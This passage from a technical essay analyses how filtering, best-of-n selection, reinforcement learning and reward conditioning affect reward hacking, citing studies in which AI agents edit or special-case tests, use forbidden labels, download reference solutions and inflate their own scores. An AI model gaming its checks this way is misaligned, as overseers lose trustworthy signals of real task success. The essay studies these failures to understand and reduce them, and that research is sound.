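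The judges could also count a submission as reward hacking if it did much worse on the held-out set without containing a deliberate exploit. For example, a standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would use near-duplicates automatically. But in the runs that both judges classed as reward hacking, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time.

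The low rate on the no-signal tasks is weak evidence against the claim. Honest work had no chance of real success there, but agents didn't have to reach any threshold and could submit predictions no better than chance. Many agents did use the forbidden test labels to compare models, but the judges didn't count this unless the final submission exploited the labels. A filter that required 55% accuracy would keep almost only exploits, even if most agents never took one. With 10,000 rows of data, the public test set has 2,000 rows, and a fixed honest predictor would reach 55% accuracy on it only about four times in a million.

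Prasad and colleagues suggest that reward hacking fell with larger datasets because the honest signal became easier to learn. The rate didn't fall this way on the entity-overlap tasks, where they think the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score. This fits the claim, but dataset size can also change how hard the exploit is. On a task with no signal, the best of 100 random sets of predictions would be about 77% accurate on 20 public test rows, but only about 53% accurate on 2,000. Small datasets therefore make it easier to overfit the public labels, including by accident.

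In half the runs, the prompt also warned against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. This lowered the reward-hacking rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the difference. Its rate fell by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. Selection can weaken the effect of such warnings. In the example with ten experiments, halving the chance of trying the shortcut in each one would cut the final rate by less than half, from 65% to 40%.

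### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in two programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. The instructions told agents to follow the specification and stop if they found a faulty test, so any pass was an exploit. Filtering for passes on these tasks would therefore return only exploits, whatever the model. The useful measurement is the overall pass rate, which shows how often the model successfully exploits the tests.

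That rate varied greatly across benchmarks and prompts. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one altered version of SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, but only 2.9% in the corresponding version of LiveCodeBench, which uses shorter programming problems. On another altered version of LiveCodeBench, changing the prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. These rates may not apply to solvable tasks, because repeated failure can itself lead a model to try an exploit.

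Zhong and colleagues also compared giving agents one submission with giving them up to ten, with feedback after each failure. On altered SWE-bench tasks, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%. If each submission had an independent 33% chance of passing by cheating, ten submissions would produce such a pass 98% of the time. Agents could run the tests before submitting, so even the first submission may have followed several attempts. But the small increase suggests that agents that didn't cheat at first mostly continued not to. Roth and colleagues found that cheating also persisted. Over ten consecutive Wordle games in one conversation, a model that had opened the solution once almost always did so again.

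Retrying within one conversation is therefore a poor substitute for the independent samples that a filter uses. If an agent's early decisions determine whether it will cheat, starting many fresh runs and keeping the ones that pass could find exploits that repeated attempts in a single run would miss.

The easier a task was in the original SWE-bench, the more often agents cheated on its altered version. This appears to contradict the claim, but honest work could not pass any of the altered tasks, so the original difficulty could affect only the exploits. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents may need to understand a complicated project even to cheat on it. If so, the result supports the prediction that harder exploits are less common, and a harder task can lower the pass rates of both honest work and cheating.

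Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them but allowed other exploits, such as code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer.

Another remedy was to let agents report a faulty task and stop, which reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks from 54% to 9%. There would then be far fewer exploits per thousand runs, but a filter for passing runs would discard the reports, and every run it kept would still be an exploit.

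### Scores that honest work cannot reach

Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, studied models that wrote probabilistic programs, which describe how data could have arisen by chance. A program's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed data. In the main experiment, the data were three coin flips, with eight possible outcomes. An honest program's probabilities for these outcomes add up to 1, so none can exceed 1 and the score can't exceed 0.

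The programming language also lets a program add any amount to its own score. Some generated programs did this in a line labeled "regularisation", a term that normally means a legitimate adjustment to a statistical model. Across seven language models without this reward training, an automatic check flagged fewer than 1% of programs as exploits.

The threshold determines whether such rare exploits matter. A simple honest program that treats every bias of the coin as equally likely scores −1.4 if all three flips match and −2.5 otherwise, so it would always pass a filter set slightly below −2.5. Only exploits could pass a filter set at 3, however rare they were. The claim about the most likely route holds in both cases, but exploits are the only route past the second filter.

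Karwowski and colleagues observed programs with very high scores during two reinforcement learning runs, so their numbers don't show how often the original model would have produced such programs. Programs with added score terms made up 4.6% and 3.6% of the valid programs in the two runs, but only 0.37% and 0.25% of valid programs scored above 0, the honest limit. So at most about one in twelve programs with an added term exceeded that limit. Every program that scored above 3 contained an added term.

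The researchers also designed a restricted language that forbids added score terms and requires a program to use each data point exactly once. They proved that programs in this language can't inflate their scores in this way. The restriction also excludes some honest work. Only about 62% of 1,163 existing models in Stan, a similar language, would fit a practical version of the rules with at most minor changes.

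### Exploit rates before and after selection

The most direct test would compare the same tasks with and without selection, and *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* comes closest to this. Two models each attempted 89 computer tasks, four times without selection and four times in each of several settings where a separate model chose among candidate actions at every turn. Another model, with access to the tests and reference solutions, then checked every passing attempt for reward hacking.

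| | Attempts | Passes | Exploits among the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 712 | 430 | 4 (0.9%) |
| Four candidates per turn | 1,424 | 931 | 9 (1.0%) |
| Eight candidates per turn | 1,424 | 939 | 4 (0.4%) |

Without selection, honest passes outnumbered exploits by about 107 to 1, and 60% of attempts passed. Filtering those attempts for passes could make exploits at most 1.7 times as common, raising them from 0.6% of attempts to 0.9% of passes. If the claim is true, exploits should stay rare after filtering when honest success is this common. The null result is compatible with the claim but is weak evidence for it, because the experiment didn't test what happens when honest success is rare.

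The second model had to choose the action most likely to make genuine progress, so it could reject an exploit that would have passed the tests. There were also only 17 exploits in total, too few to rule out even a doubling of the exploit rate under selection.

The overall odds may also hide large differences between tasks. Five of the 89 tasks account for at least 12 of the 17 exploits. In three cases, agents asked to repair the OCaml compiler downloaded the published fix, and two of these cases happened without selection. One of the two models had failed that task in three of its four attempts without selection, so honest success was far from certain. Selection clearly contributed in another case, where the second model repeatedly chose actions on an ambiguous task that led the agent to download the benchmark and read its reference solution.

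A stronger test would use tasks that an agent passes honestly about once in a thousand runs, and would select whole runs by their visible test scores.

Selection by score can also coincide with less reward hacking. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a process that repeatedly rewrites the software around a model and selects the rewrites by score. The researchers tested three versions of the agent on 38 cases of kernel engineering, a kind of programming task not used in the selection. The original version hacked the reward in 55% of cases (about 21), a later one in 39% (about 15) and one later still in 32% (about 12). An agent designed by people had a rate of 39%.

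This experiment selected agent designs rather than individual outputs, and it measured reward hacking on different tasks from those used for selection. The researchers found no sign that the improved agents were exploiting the grade. If careful work was the most reliable way to earn a good grade, selection could have favored designs that encouraged it, and the agents could have kept working carefully on the new tasks. This would fit the claim, but the researchers didn't identify which rewrites reduced the reward hacking.

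## Whether reinforcement learning settles on the same route as filtering

Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, and the new weights affect every later sample. It could therefore favor a different route from the one a filter on the base model selects, even when both use the same score.

### A dispute about causes and correlations

In the 2022 dispute, davidad held that filtering preserves the base model's correlation between looking well reasoned and being coherent, while reinforcement learning breaks it. The argument also assumes that human raters make systematic mistakes, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". Buck accepted that raters make such mistakes and that the base model has the correlation, but was unsure how training and filtering affect it. Another commenter, Erik Jenner, doubted that the two methods would differ in this way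 at the same score, because a strict enough filter can also destroy the correlation. Filtering may seem safer only because it is impractical to filter as hard as training optimizes.

Sam Marks supplied an example in which training does do worse. A model has three parts. The first tries to be both true and persuasive and contributes an amount a, the second tries only to be true and contributes b, and the third tries only to persuade and contributes c. Three weights that add up to 1 set how much each part influences the output:

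truth = w₁ · a + w₂ · b

persuasiveness = w₁ · a + w₃ · c

The developer can measure only persuasiveness. Suppose the weights are equal, and a, b and c are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 1, 1 and 2. Truth then averages 0.67 and persuasiveness averages 1. Among outputs with a persuasiveness of 2, truth averages 1.17, because a high persuasiveness score is partly due to a high a. If training can change only the weights, it puts all the weight on c, which raises average persuasiveness to 2 and lowers average truth to 0.

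With different averages, training can instead produce more truthful outputs than filtering. If a averages 2 and c averages 1, training puts all the weight on the first part, and both truth and persuasiveness average 2. Outputs of the original model with a persuasiveness of 2 have an average truth of only 1.5. The result of training depends on which part produces the most persuasiveness per unit of weight. Training can also reach scores that filtering cannot reach in practice. If c averaged 10 in the first version, training would give an average persuasiveness of 10, while a filter would need more than 10^40 samples to find one such output.

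Paul Christiano replied that the trained model does worse only because it can't represent the filtered distribution. His claim is supported by the fact that tilting the original model until persuasiveness averages 2 gives an average truth of 1.17, the same as filtering. Since training with a KL penalty ideally produces the tilted model, any difference in this example must come from the limits of the model or the optimizer. Christiano added that without a penalty, the result depends on the details of gradient descent.

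Marks agreed that the architecture was the constraint, but doubted that real networks could represent a reweighted base model accurately. Marks also put little weight on the example as an explanation of overoptimization, because overoptimization occurs under best-of-n too, whereas in the example stricter filtering always increases truth.

davidad's response concerned the optimizer. A penalty might restore the base model's correlations eventually, but gradient descent could collapse onto a few kinds of output before the penalty had much effect. LawrenceC's answer was to use a stronger penalty. Both sides can be right, because the ideal solution and the path that training takes toward it are separate matters.

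### Filtering and retraining repeatedly

The simplest form of reinforcement learning alternates between filtering the model's outputs and training the model on those that pass. The result depends on what the model learns from them.

On the hard programming task described earlier, honest attempts outnumber exploit attempts by 196 to 1, but exploit attempts pass 80% of the time and honest ones 0.1% of the time. After the first filter, exploits outnumber honest solutions by about 4 to 1. A model that learns to reproduce exactly the outputs that passed will pass every time, so a second filter removes nothing and the ratio stays at about 4 to 1 however often the developer repeats the procedure.

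A different model might learn only what type of attempt to make. After the first round it makes about four exploit attempts for every honest one, but each type still passes as often as before. The second filter multiplies the odds by 800 again, and after k rounds

odds of exploits to honest solutions = (1/196) · 800^k

That is about 3,300 to 1 after two rounds and 2.6 million to 1 after three.

Learning can also change which route is most common. On the easier version of the task, where 10% of honest attempts pass, exploits make up 4% of the survivors after one round. If the model learns only which type of attempt to make, the exploits' share rises to 25%, 72% and 95% in the next three rounds. The type with the highest pass rate eventually becomes the most common if the model samples it, and the base model's odds affect only how long this takes. A forecast from the base model's likeliest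 route would be right for the first two rounds and wrong from the third.

Real models also get better at solving tasks honestly. If the first round of training raised the honest pass rate from 10% to 80%, later rounds would leave the odds at about 24 to 1 in favor of honest solutions. The outcome then depends on whether the model learns to do the task faster than it learns to exploit the tests.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that learns types. They trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when the question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were the same apart from the label, and the model adopted each character about half the time.

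The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions with label A, rewarding only correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. It had learned a type of behavior and applied it on both labels, even though the training never tested label B and so would have allowed it to keep choosing either character there. The researchers had built these two types into the model, so the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select a type, but not how often it does so in ordinary models.

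A forecast based on the initial odds may work better for some families of models than for others. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, Alibaba's Qwen models learned exploits very slowly under reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked them to look for some. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a habit of exploiting from one problem to another. In fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily.

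### How gradient steps change the odds

Most reinforcement learning doesn't retrain the model fully on its successes before sampling again. It takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the average reward, a method called policy gradient. Consider a model with one adjustable number z for each route, which chooses route i with probability

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

This is the softmax formula, which language models use to choose tokens. If route i has reward r_i and the current average reward is r̄, then the derivative of the average reward with respect to z_i is

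p_i · (r_i − r̄)

When training follows this derivative in very small steps, the log odds between two routes change at the rate

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i · (r_i − r̄) − p_j · (r_j − r̄)

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*) and Barzdukas and colleagues both derive results from this equation. If the two routes have the same reward r, the right-hand side becomes (p_i − p_j) · (r − r̄). This is positive when route i is the likelier of the two and the model's average reward r̄ is still below r. The likelier route then becomes even likelier relative to the other, though both have the same reward, because the model samples it more often and so reinforces it more often.

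The same equation gives the size of the effect. For two routes with equal rewards, the difference between e^(−z_i) and e^(−z_j) stays constant during training. In the first example, the base model solved the task 8% of the time, edited the tests 2% of the time and otherwise failed. The table treats these as three routes and shows how the odds of an honest solution versus edited tests change during training.

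| Pass rate reached in training | Small softmax steps | Filtering or tilting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (base model) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 9.8 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 90% | 27 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 99% | 88 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 276 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The effect helps here because honest work starts out ahead. But on the hard task, exploits start ahead, with passing exploits at 0.4% of samples and passing honest solutions at 0.098%. By the time the pass rate reaches 99%, exploits outnumber honest solutions by about 420 to 1. Honest solutions first rise to 1.1% of outputs and then fall to 0.23%, even though the scoring never penalizes them. Tilting to the same pass rate would leave honest solutions at about 19.5%.

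Rewards matter too, but their effect can come late. In an earlier example, honest work had a probability of 10% and a reward of 1, and an exploit had a probability of 0.1% and a reward of 3. The derivative is about 0.090 for honest work and 0.003 for the exploit, so honest work's lead grows at first. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that only the routes with the highest reward survive indefinite training, so the exploit eventually replaces honest work, though a developer who stopped training early might never see it.

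Sinha and colleagues argue that this collapse is unavoidable for any method that maximizes average reward, whatever the algorithm. That is too strong, because another algorithm with the same objective avoids it when rewards are equal. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the model's probabilities change, not by how much its parameters do. In the softmax model, as *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes, each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of its value times the step size, then renormalizes. In very small steps this becomes

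d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = r_i − r_j

Two routes with equal rewards keep their initial odds relative to each other throughout training. With fixed rewards, the model after time t is exactly the base model tilted with constant t, so the exploit with a reward of 3 becomes more likely than honest work at t = 2.3. Evolutionary biologists use the same equation, called replicator dynamics, for types that reproduce at different rates. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects their work to reinforcement learning.

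In practice, the algorithm estimates rewards from a limited number of samples. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) shows that the probabilities then follow the replicator path with random fluctuations, so even the natural gradient preserves the odds only approximately in a single run.

### Networks that share parameters between routes

A language model doesn't have a separate number for each route. The same weights affect all of them, so making honest solutions more probable may also make exploits more probable. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived an equation that allows for this. It assumes a pass/fail score that never rejects a correct output. Let q be the pass rate and h the share of exploits among passing outputs. Write g_E, g_H and g_F for the directions in which changing the weights most increases the log probability of exploits, honest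 solutions and failures. The log odds of exploits to honest solutions then change at the rate

q(1 − q) · [ (g_E − g_H) · (g_H − g_F) + h · |g_E − g_H|² ]

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with the exploits' current share because every passing exploit adds to the reward signal. The first term measures whether the changes that favor honest solutions over failures also favor exploits over honest solutions. They might if paying close attention to the tests helps a model write correct programs but helps it find exploits even more.

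In the model with one number per route, the first term is −1 and the second is 2h, so exploits gain only if they already make up more than half of the passing outputs. That agrees with the softmax result. In a real network the first term can be positive, and exploits can then gain even when they are a small minority of the passing outputs, so the odds in the base model alone don't determine whether exploits gain.

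Moya and colleagues also found that honest solutions become less common in absolute terms, even as the reward rises, when the loss from the shift toward exploits exceeds the honest share of the increase in passes. They observed this pattern in an experiment with a language model.

The training record can't show whether reinforcement learning is favoring exploits over correct solutions. Swapping the labels "correct" and "exploit" among the passing outputs would leave the prompts, samples and rewards unchanged. Moya and colleagues therefore prove that no method relying only on that record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer exploits without reducing correct solutions. They propose checking some passing outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust the training direction.

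### Routes that training never samples

The equations use exact averages over everything the model might do, but a training run uses only the outputs it samples. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If every output in the group fails, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt (*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

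On the hard task, 73% of 64-sample groups contain no pass. The first pass is an exploit about 80% of the time, and reinforcing it makes further exploits more likely. Chance can therefore matter a great deal early in a run. A route with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million samples. If it never appears, its reward has no effect on training, as with the adversarial sentence.

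Training can make a route more likely even if the model has never sampled it in full. Suppose a task requires 20 decisions and the base model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts. If the reward gives credit for each correct decision, training might raise every decision to 99%, and the model would then succeed 82% of the time. With a single pass/fail reward at the end, a few thousand samples would probably include no successes to learn from. Partial credit can lead a model to a rare exploit in the same way.

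There is some evidence that training with automatic checks often narrows what a model can do. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that training frequently raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its average pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but its average pass@50 falls from 99.5% to 50%.

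We would expect this pattern if training mostly concentrates on successes that the base model could already sample. It doesn't prove that training can never find anything new, since a model can gain some new solutions while losing more old ones. The measurement also suggests that sampling the base model is a practical test for exploits. If an exploit never appears in many thousands of samples, a short training run is unlikely to reinforce it first, though a long run may still reach it step by step.

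### How near the base model training stays

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than supervised training does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. Their reinforcement learning used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' earlier abilities much better than supervised training on other models' solutions.

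One experiment on the cause of forgetting trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for any even image, so many different labelings were correct. Reinforcement learning ended up closer to the original network than supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels did. KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. With language models, the equivalent figure was 71%. Supervised training on correct labels chosen to move the network least caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of algorithm therefore affected forgetting only by determining where the network ended up.

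A further comparison shows that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model mainly because it learns from the model's own outputs, as repeated filtering does. A version that sampled from the model and trained only on correct outputs behaved much like GRPO, which also learns from failures. Methods that used outputs from elsewhere moved the model further, whether or not they included failures.

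Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem that, for pass/fail rewards, policy gradient converges to the always-passing model with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, among those the architecture can represent. If the architecture can represent every distribution, this is the filtered base model, so the likeliest route has exactly the same advantage over other routes as it does under filtering.

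The proof has conditions that ordinary training doesn't meet. It assumes training that alternates between filtering the model's samples and refitting the model almost perfectly to those that pass, while ordinary training takes one small step and samples again. In the softmax example, the odds started at 4 to 1 and small steps moved them to 276 to 1, whereas the closest model that always passes has odds of 4 to 1. The researchers note that neural networks generally lack the geometric property that the proof needs, and they present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency.

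The experiments can't settle this either, because KL divergence is a weak test of which route a model uses. In the same example, the filtered model is 2.30 nats from the base model. A model that always solved the task and never edited the tests would be 2.53 nats away, only 0.22 nats further. One that always edited the tests would be 3.91 nats away. Training can therefore stay near the base model while abandoning a route that the filtered model uses in a fifth of cases.

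### When the ideal solution is itself narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect training with a KL penalty often produces little variety. They give two reasons, which have different implications for routes.

Outputs with equal rewards keep the base model's odds, as they do under filtering, so weakening the penalty doesn't make rare solutions more likely relative to common ones with the same reward. But a weak penalty greatly magnifies the effect of small differences in reward. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of weak regularization, a reward advantage of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. A slightly higher-scoring exploit could therefore dominate a trained model's outputs even if the base model took the honest route a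 thousand times as often.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal solution gives a nonzero probability to every output that has one under the base model, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but it offers limited reassurance because a nonzero probability can be as small as one in a billion.

Training can also be slow to reach the ideal solution. When a route has become rarer than it was in the base model, the penalty acts like a bonus for taking it, equal to β times the logarithm of how many times rarer it is. But plain gradient ascent multiplies this bonus, like any reward, by the route's current probability. Training therefore does little to restore a route it has nearly eliminated, and nothing directly to restore one the model no longer samples. This supports davidad's concern about the optimizer, although a stronger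 penalty from the start could keep the route from becoming so rare.

Methods that restore variety make the result depend less on the base model's odds. Sinha and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on a grid with four equally good regions, and it put most of its probability on one, even with a bonus for variety. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the sampled group, the model covered all four. In theory, this makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. GX-Chen and colleagues achieve a similar effect by raising the rewards of good outputs that the base model rarely produces.

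Neither method distinguishes a rare honest solution from a rare exploit with the same score. If solving the task and editing the tests count as two outcomes with equal rewards, Sinha's method would make them equally common, whatever their odds in the base model. If the edits count as ten separate outcomes, they would make up 91% of the model's outputs. The grouping of outputs therefore changes what the model learns to do under Sinha's method, but it has no effect on a filter.

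### Exploits learned from data without exploits

Training can also increase a behavior that the filter removed. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on coding problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass that test only by writing code that handled it as a special case. When the prompt encouraged passing the tests at any cost, the model did this 28% of the time.

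The researchers drew ten outputs per problem and kept one honest solution without special cases. They used an AI judge and manual checks to remove any remaining exploits, which left 146 examples. They trained the model on these examples without the encouraging prompt. On new problems of the same kind, it exploited the tests significantly more often than before training. When they instead kept the prompt in the training examples, the exploit rate fell.

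The filter removed the exploits but kept much of the reasoning that accompanies them, which may explain this result. In the honest examples, 50% of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong.

Here is how this could work with made-up numbers. Suppose that with the encouraging prompt, 60% of attempts focus on the tests and 45% of those exploit them, so 27% of all attempts are exploits. After the exploits are filtered out, 45% of the remaining attempts still focus on the tests. Without the prompt, the original model focuses on the tests in only 10% of attempts and exploits them in 4.5%. If training drops the prompt and teaches the model to focus on the tests 45% of the time, and the same share of test-focused attempts become exploits, its exploit rate without the prompt rises to about 20%. If training keeps the prompt,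 test-focused attempts fall from 60% to 45%, and exploits fall from 27% to about 20%.

This account also fits the results for other models trained on the same data. Exploits increased for GPT-4o but decreased for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high exploit rates. But for every model, removing the prompt led to more exploits than keeping it. The transfer between models suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, not only a hidden statistical signature in GPT-4o-mini's outputs. Training on the code without the reasoning would test this directly, but the researchers had not done so.

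Alex Turner, who mentored the project, thinks the result supports the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it, not only the final behavior. Others in the discussion accepted a narrower version, that training on a text makes the line of reasoning in it more likely, but the network may learn to produce the same words by a different internal process.

The odds formula for filtering correctly predicts no exploits among the selected outputs, so the experiment doesn't contradict it. The trained model exploited new problems because it learned from whole texts, under a different prompt from the one that produced them. The researchers confirmed this mechanism only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they think it almost certainly isn't why leading models exploit tests today. Even if a developer's filtered outputs contain no exploits, a model trained on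 them may still exploit tests.

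## Conditioning on success that came from luck or a hidden cause

An agent's run can score highly because its environment happened to respond well, and filtering keeps lucky runs along with skillful ones. The odds formula still gives the right shares of surviving runs, because a route's pass rate counts both kinds of success. But a model trained on those runs can learn only the choices in them, not the luck, so the most common route among past successes may work poorly in new runs.

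### Models that take a reward as an input

In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observed that a run with a mediocre reward is a perfect example of how to earn that reward. A model can therefore learn from every recorded run by predicting each action from the situation and the reward that followed. To get good behavior, the user enters a high reward. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their model matched or beat the best comparable methods on Atari games and simulated control tasks.

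Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. In situation s, with a requested reward of g, it takes action a with probability

P(a | s, g) = B(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where B is the behavior in the recorded runs. This is Bayes' rule again. The model acts as if someone had filtered the data for runs that earned exactly g.

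### A gamble

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Half of the recorded runs take the safe action and half take the risky one. The 5% of runs that get 10 all take the risky action, so a model conditioned on a reward of 10 always takes it too, and gets an average reward of 1.

| Runs the model imitates | Chooses the safe action | Average payoff |
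|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 3.00 |
| Those that paid exactly 10 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Those that paid at least 5 | 91% | 4.64 |
| Those that paid exactly 5 | 100% | 5.00 |

More data wouldn't help, because the table already assumes that the model knows every probability exactly. A more modest request would.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have this problem, because it compares the average payoffs of the two actions, 5 and 1. This is an exception to the earlier result that KL-penalized training ideally tilts the base model by the score. Training can change only the agent's actions, not the gamble's odds of winning, so its ideal result tilts each action by its average payoff. Tilting whole runs by their payoffs would favor the gamble once the constant exceeded 0.44, but only by making the gamble win more often.

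The gamble is better than playing safe when a developer can make at least seven attempts and keep only the best payoff. But it's a mistake to imitate the best of many runs and then expect the same payoff from a single run.

### Separating luck from choice

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the failure in a similar game. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its average reward is −2.5. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 picks the second action a third of the time, because the data it imitates excludes the losing runs. They proved that such a model can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a run achieved it gives no extra information about how the environment responded.

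Their remedy uses a network to sort the runs into groups, so that a run's group helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses. It then relabels each run with the average reward of its group and trains the model on these labels. In the gamble above, the safe runs would be labeled 5 and the risky runs 1. No run would be labeled 10, so requesting the highest label, 5, would lead to the safe action.

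The remedy raised the average payoff on Paster and colleagues' gambling task from −0.02 to 1.0, the best possible average. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random, it raised the win rate from 57% to 81%. Giving the ordinary reward-conditioned model 20 times as much data on 2048 made no difference. The remedy depends on predicting the environment fairly well, and Paster and colleagues warn that its training can be sensitive to the settings.

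Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that this method ignores randomness in the rewards and can mix two different behaviors that have the same average reward. They instead condition on a learned summary of the future that must carry no information about chance events. A second network estimates the average reward for each summary, and the agent uses the summary with the highest estimate. Their method did much better than ordinary reward conditioning when the environment was very random and the recorded behavior was poor.

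A high reward can also come from a weak opponent. One remedy is to condition on the worst-case reward. But *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) notes that an earlier method of this kind estimates the worst-case reward correctly only if the game has no random events.

How much randomness is too much depends on how rare the requested reward is. For a task with one step and rewards between 0 and 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that the average reward falls short of the requested one by at most

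ε · (1/α + 2)

where ε is the probability that the environment departs from its usual response, and α is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested reward. If ε is one in a thousand and 1% of runs earned that reward, the shortfall is at most 0.10. If only 0.1% of runs earned it, the limit is 1.00, which guarantees nothing. A developer who asks for rarer successes therefore needs a more predictable environment.

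### Why pass/fail success is safer

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proved that imitating successful runs never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment, if the imitation is exact. The gamble is consistent with this result, because if success means a payoff of 10, conditioning on it doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. The average payoff falls because reaching that threshold is a bad proxy for a high average payoff.

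Russo also describes a way to convert graded payoffs to pass or fail that avoids this flaw. Each run passes with probability proportional to its payoff. In the gamble, a payoff of 10 always passes and a payoff of 5 passes half the time. Safe runs pass five times as often as risky ones, so a model that imitates the passing runs plays safe 83% of the time and earns 4.33 on average, up from 3. For a single choice like this one, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' pass rates divided by the square of their mean, which here is 0.04/0.09, or 44%.

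This rule also shows the method's main weakness. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating the successes raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad one succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Both actions produce the same number of successes, so the new model chooses them equally often. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure, since always taking the good action would succeed 90% of the time. But the success rate has risen from 18% to 50%, and a second round with fresh data would raise it to 82%.

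When payoffs are graded, raising the threshold can improve selection up to a point and then make it worse. Russo imagines 100 actions, one of which reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.9, the reliable action passes 58% of the time and a typical volatile one passes 20% of the time. At 0.99, those rates fall to 1.5% and 6.4%, so the filter selects for the volatile actions.

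This kind of luck doesn't affect a model that only writes text, because its own choices fully determine the text. Russo points out that in this case, imitating the successful outputs exactly also reproduces their success rate. Luck does play a role when an agent runs unreliable tests or uses a website that changes, and when the score itself is noisy.

### Ratings as rewards

The same technique works with human ratings. A developer puts each text's rating at its beginning, trains a language model on the result, and then prompts the model with a high rating. There are reasonable grounds to prefer this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Conditioning is meant to reproduce the whole variety of answers that earn a given rating, which is useful to someone who wants several suggestions, whereas reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty tends to settle on a few. The user can also request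 a rating that is good but not extreme, much as a quantilizer does, instead of pushing toward whatever fools the raters most. A model that had correctly learned to produce text scoring between 99 and 100 would never return the adversarial sentence from the earlier example, which scored 100,000.

Conditioning also has drawbacks. Learning what answers at every rating look like is harder than learning to score well, and the results are often worse. Answers that exploit the raters' biases remain, and their share can grow as the requested rating rises. For agents that act in the world, variety matters less and the case for conditioning is weaker.

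Conditioning on a high rating also favors answers that divide raters, even when those answers are worse on average. Suppose one style of answer always gets 5 out of 10, while another gets a 10 from one rater in ten and a 0 from everyone else, for an average of 1. A model asked for a 10 writes in the second style, while reinforcement learning on the average rating would avoid it.

### When the likeliest author isn't human

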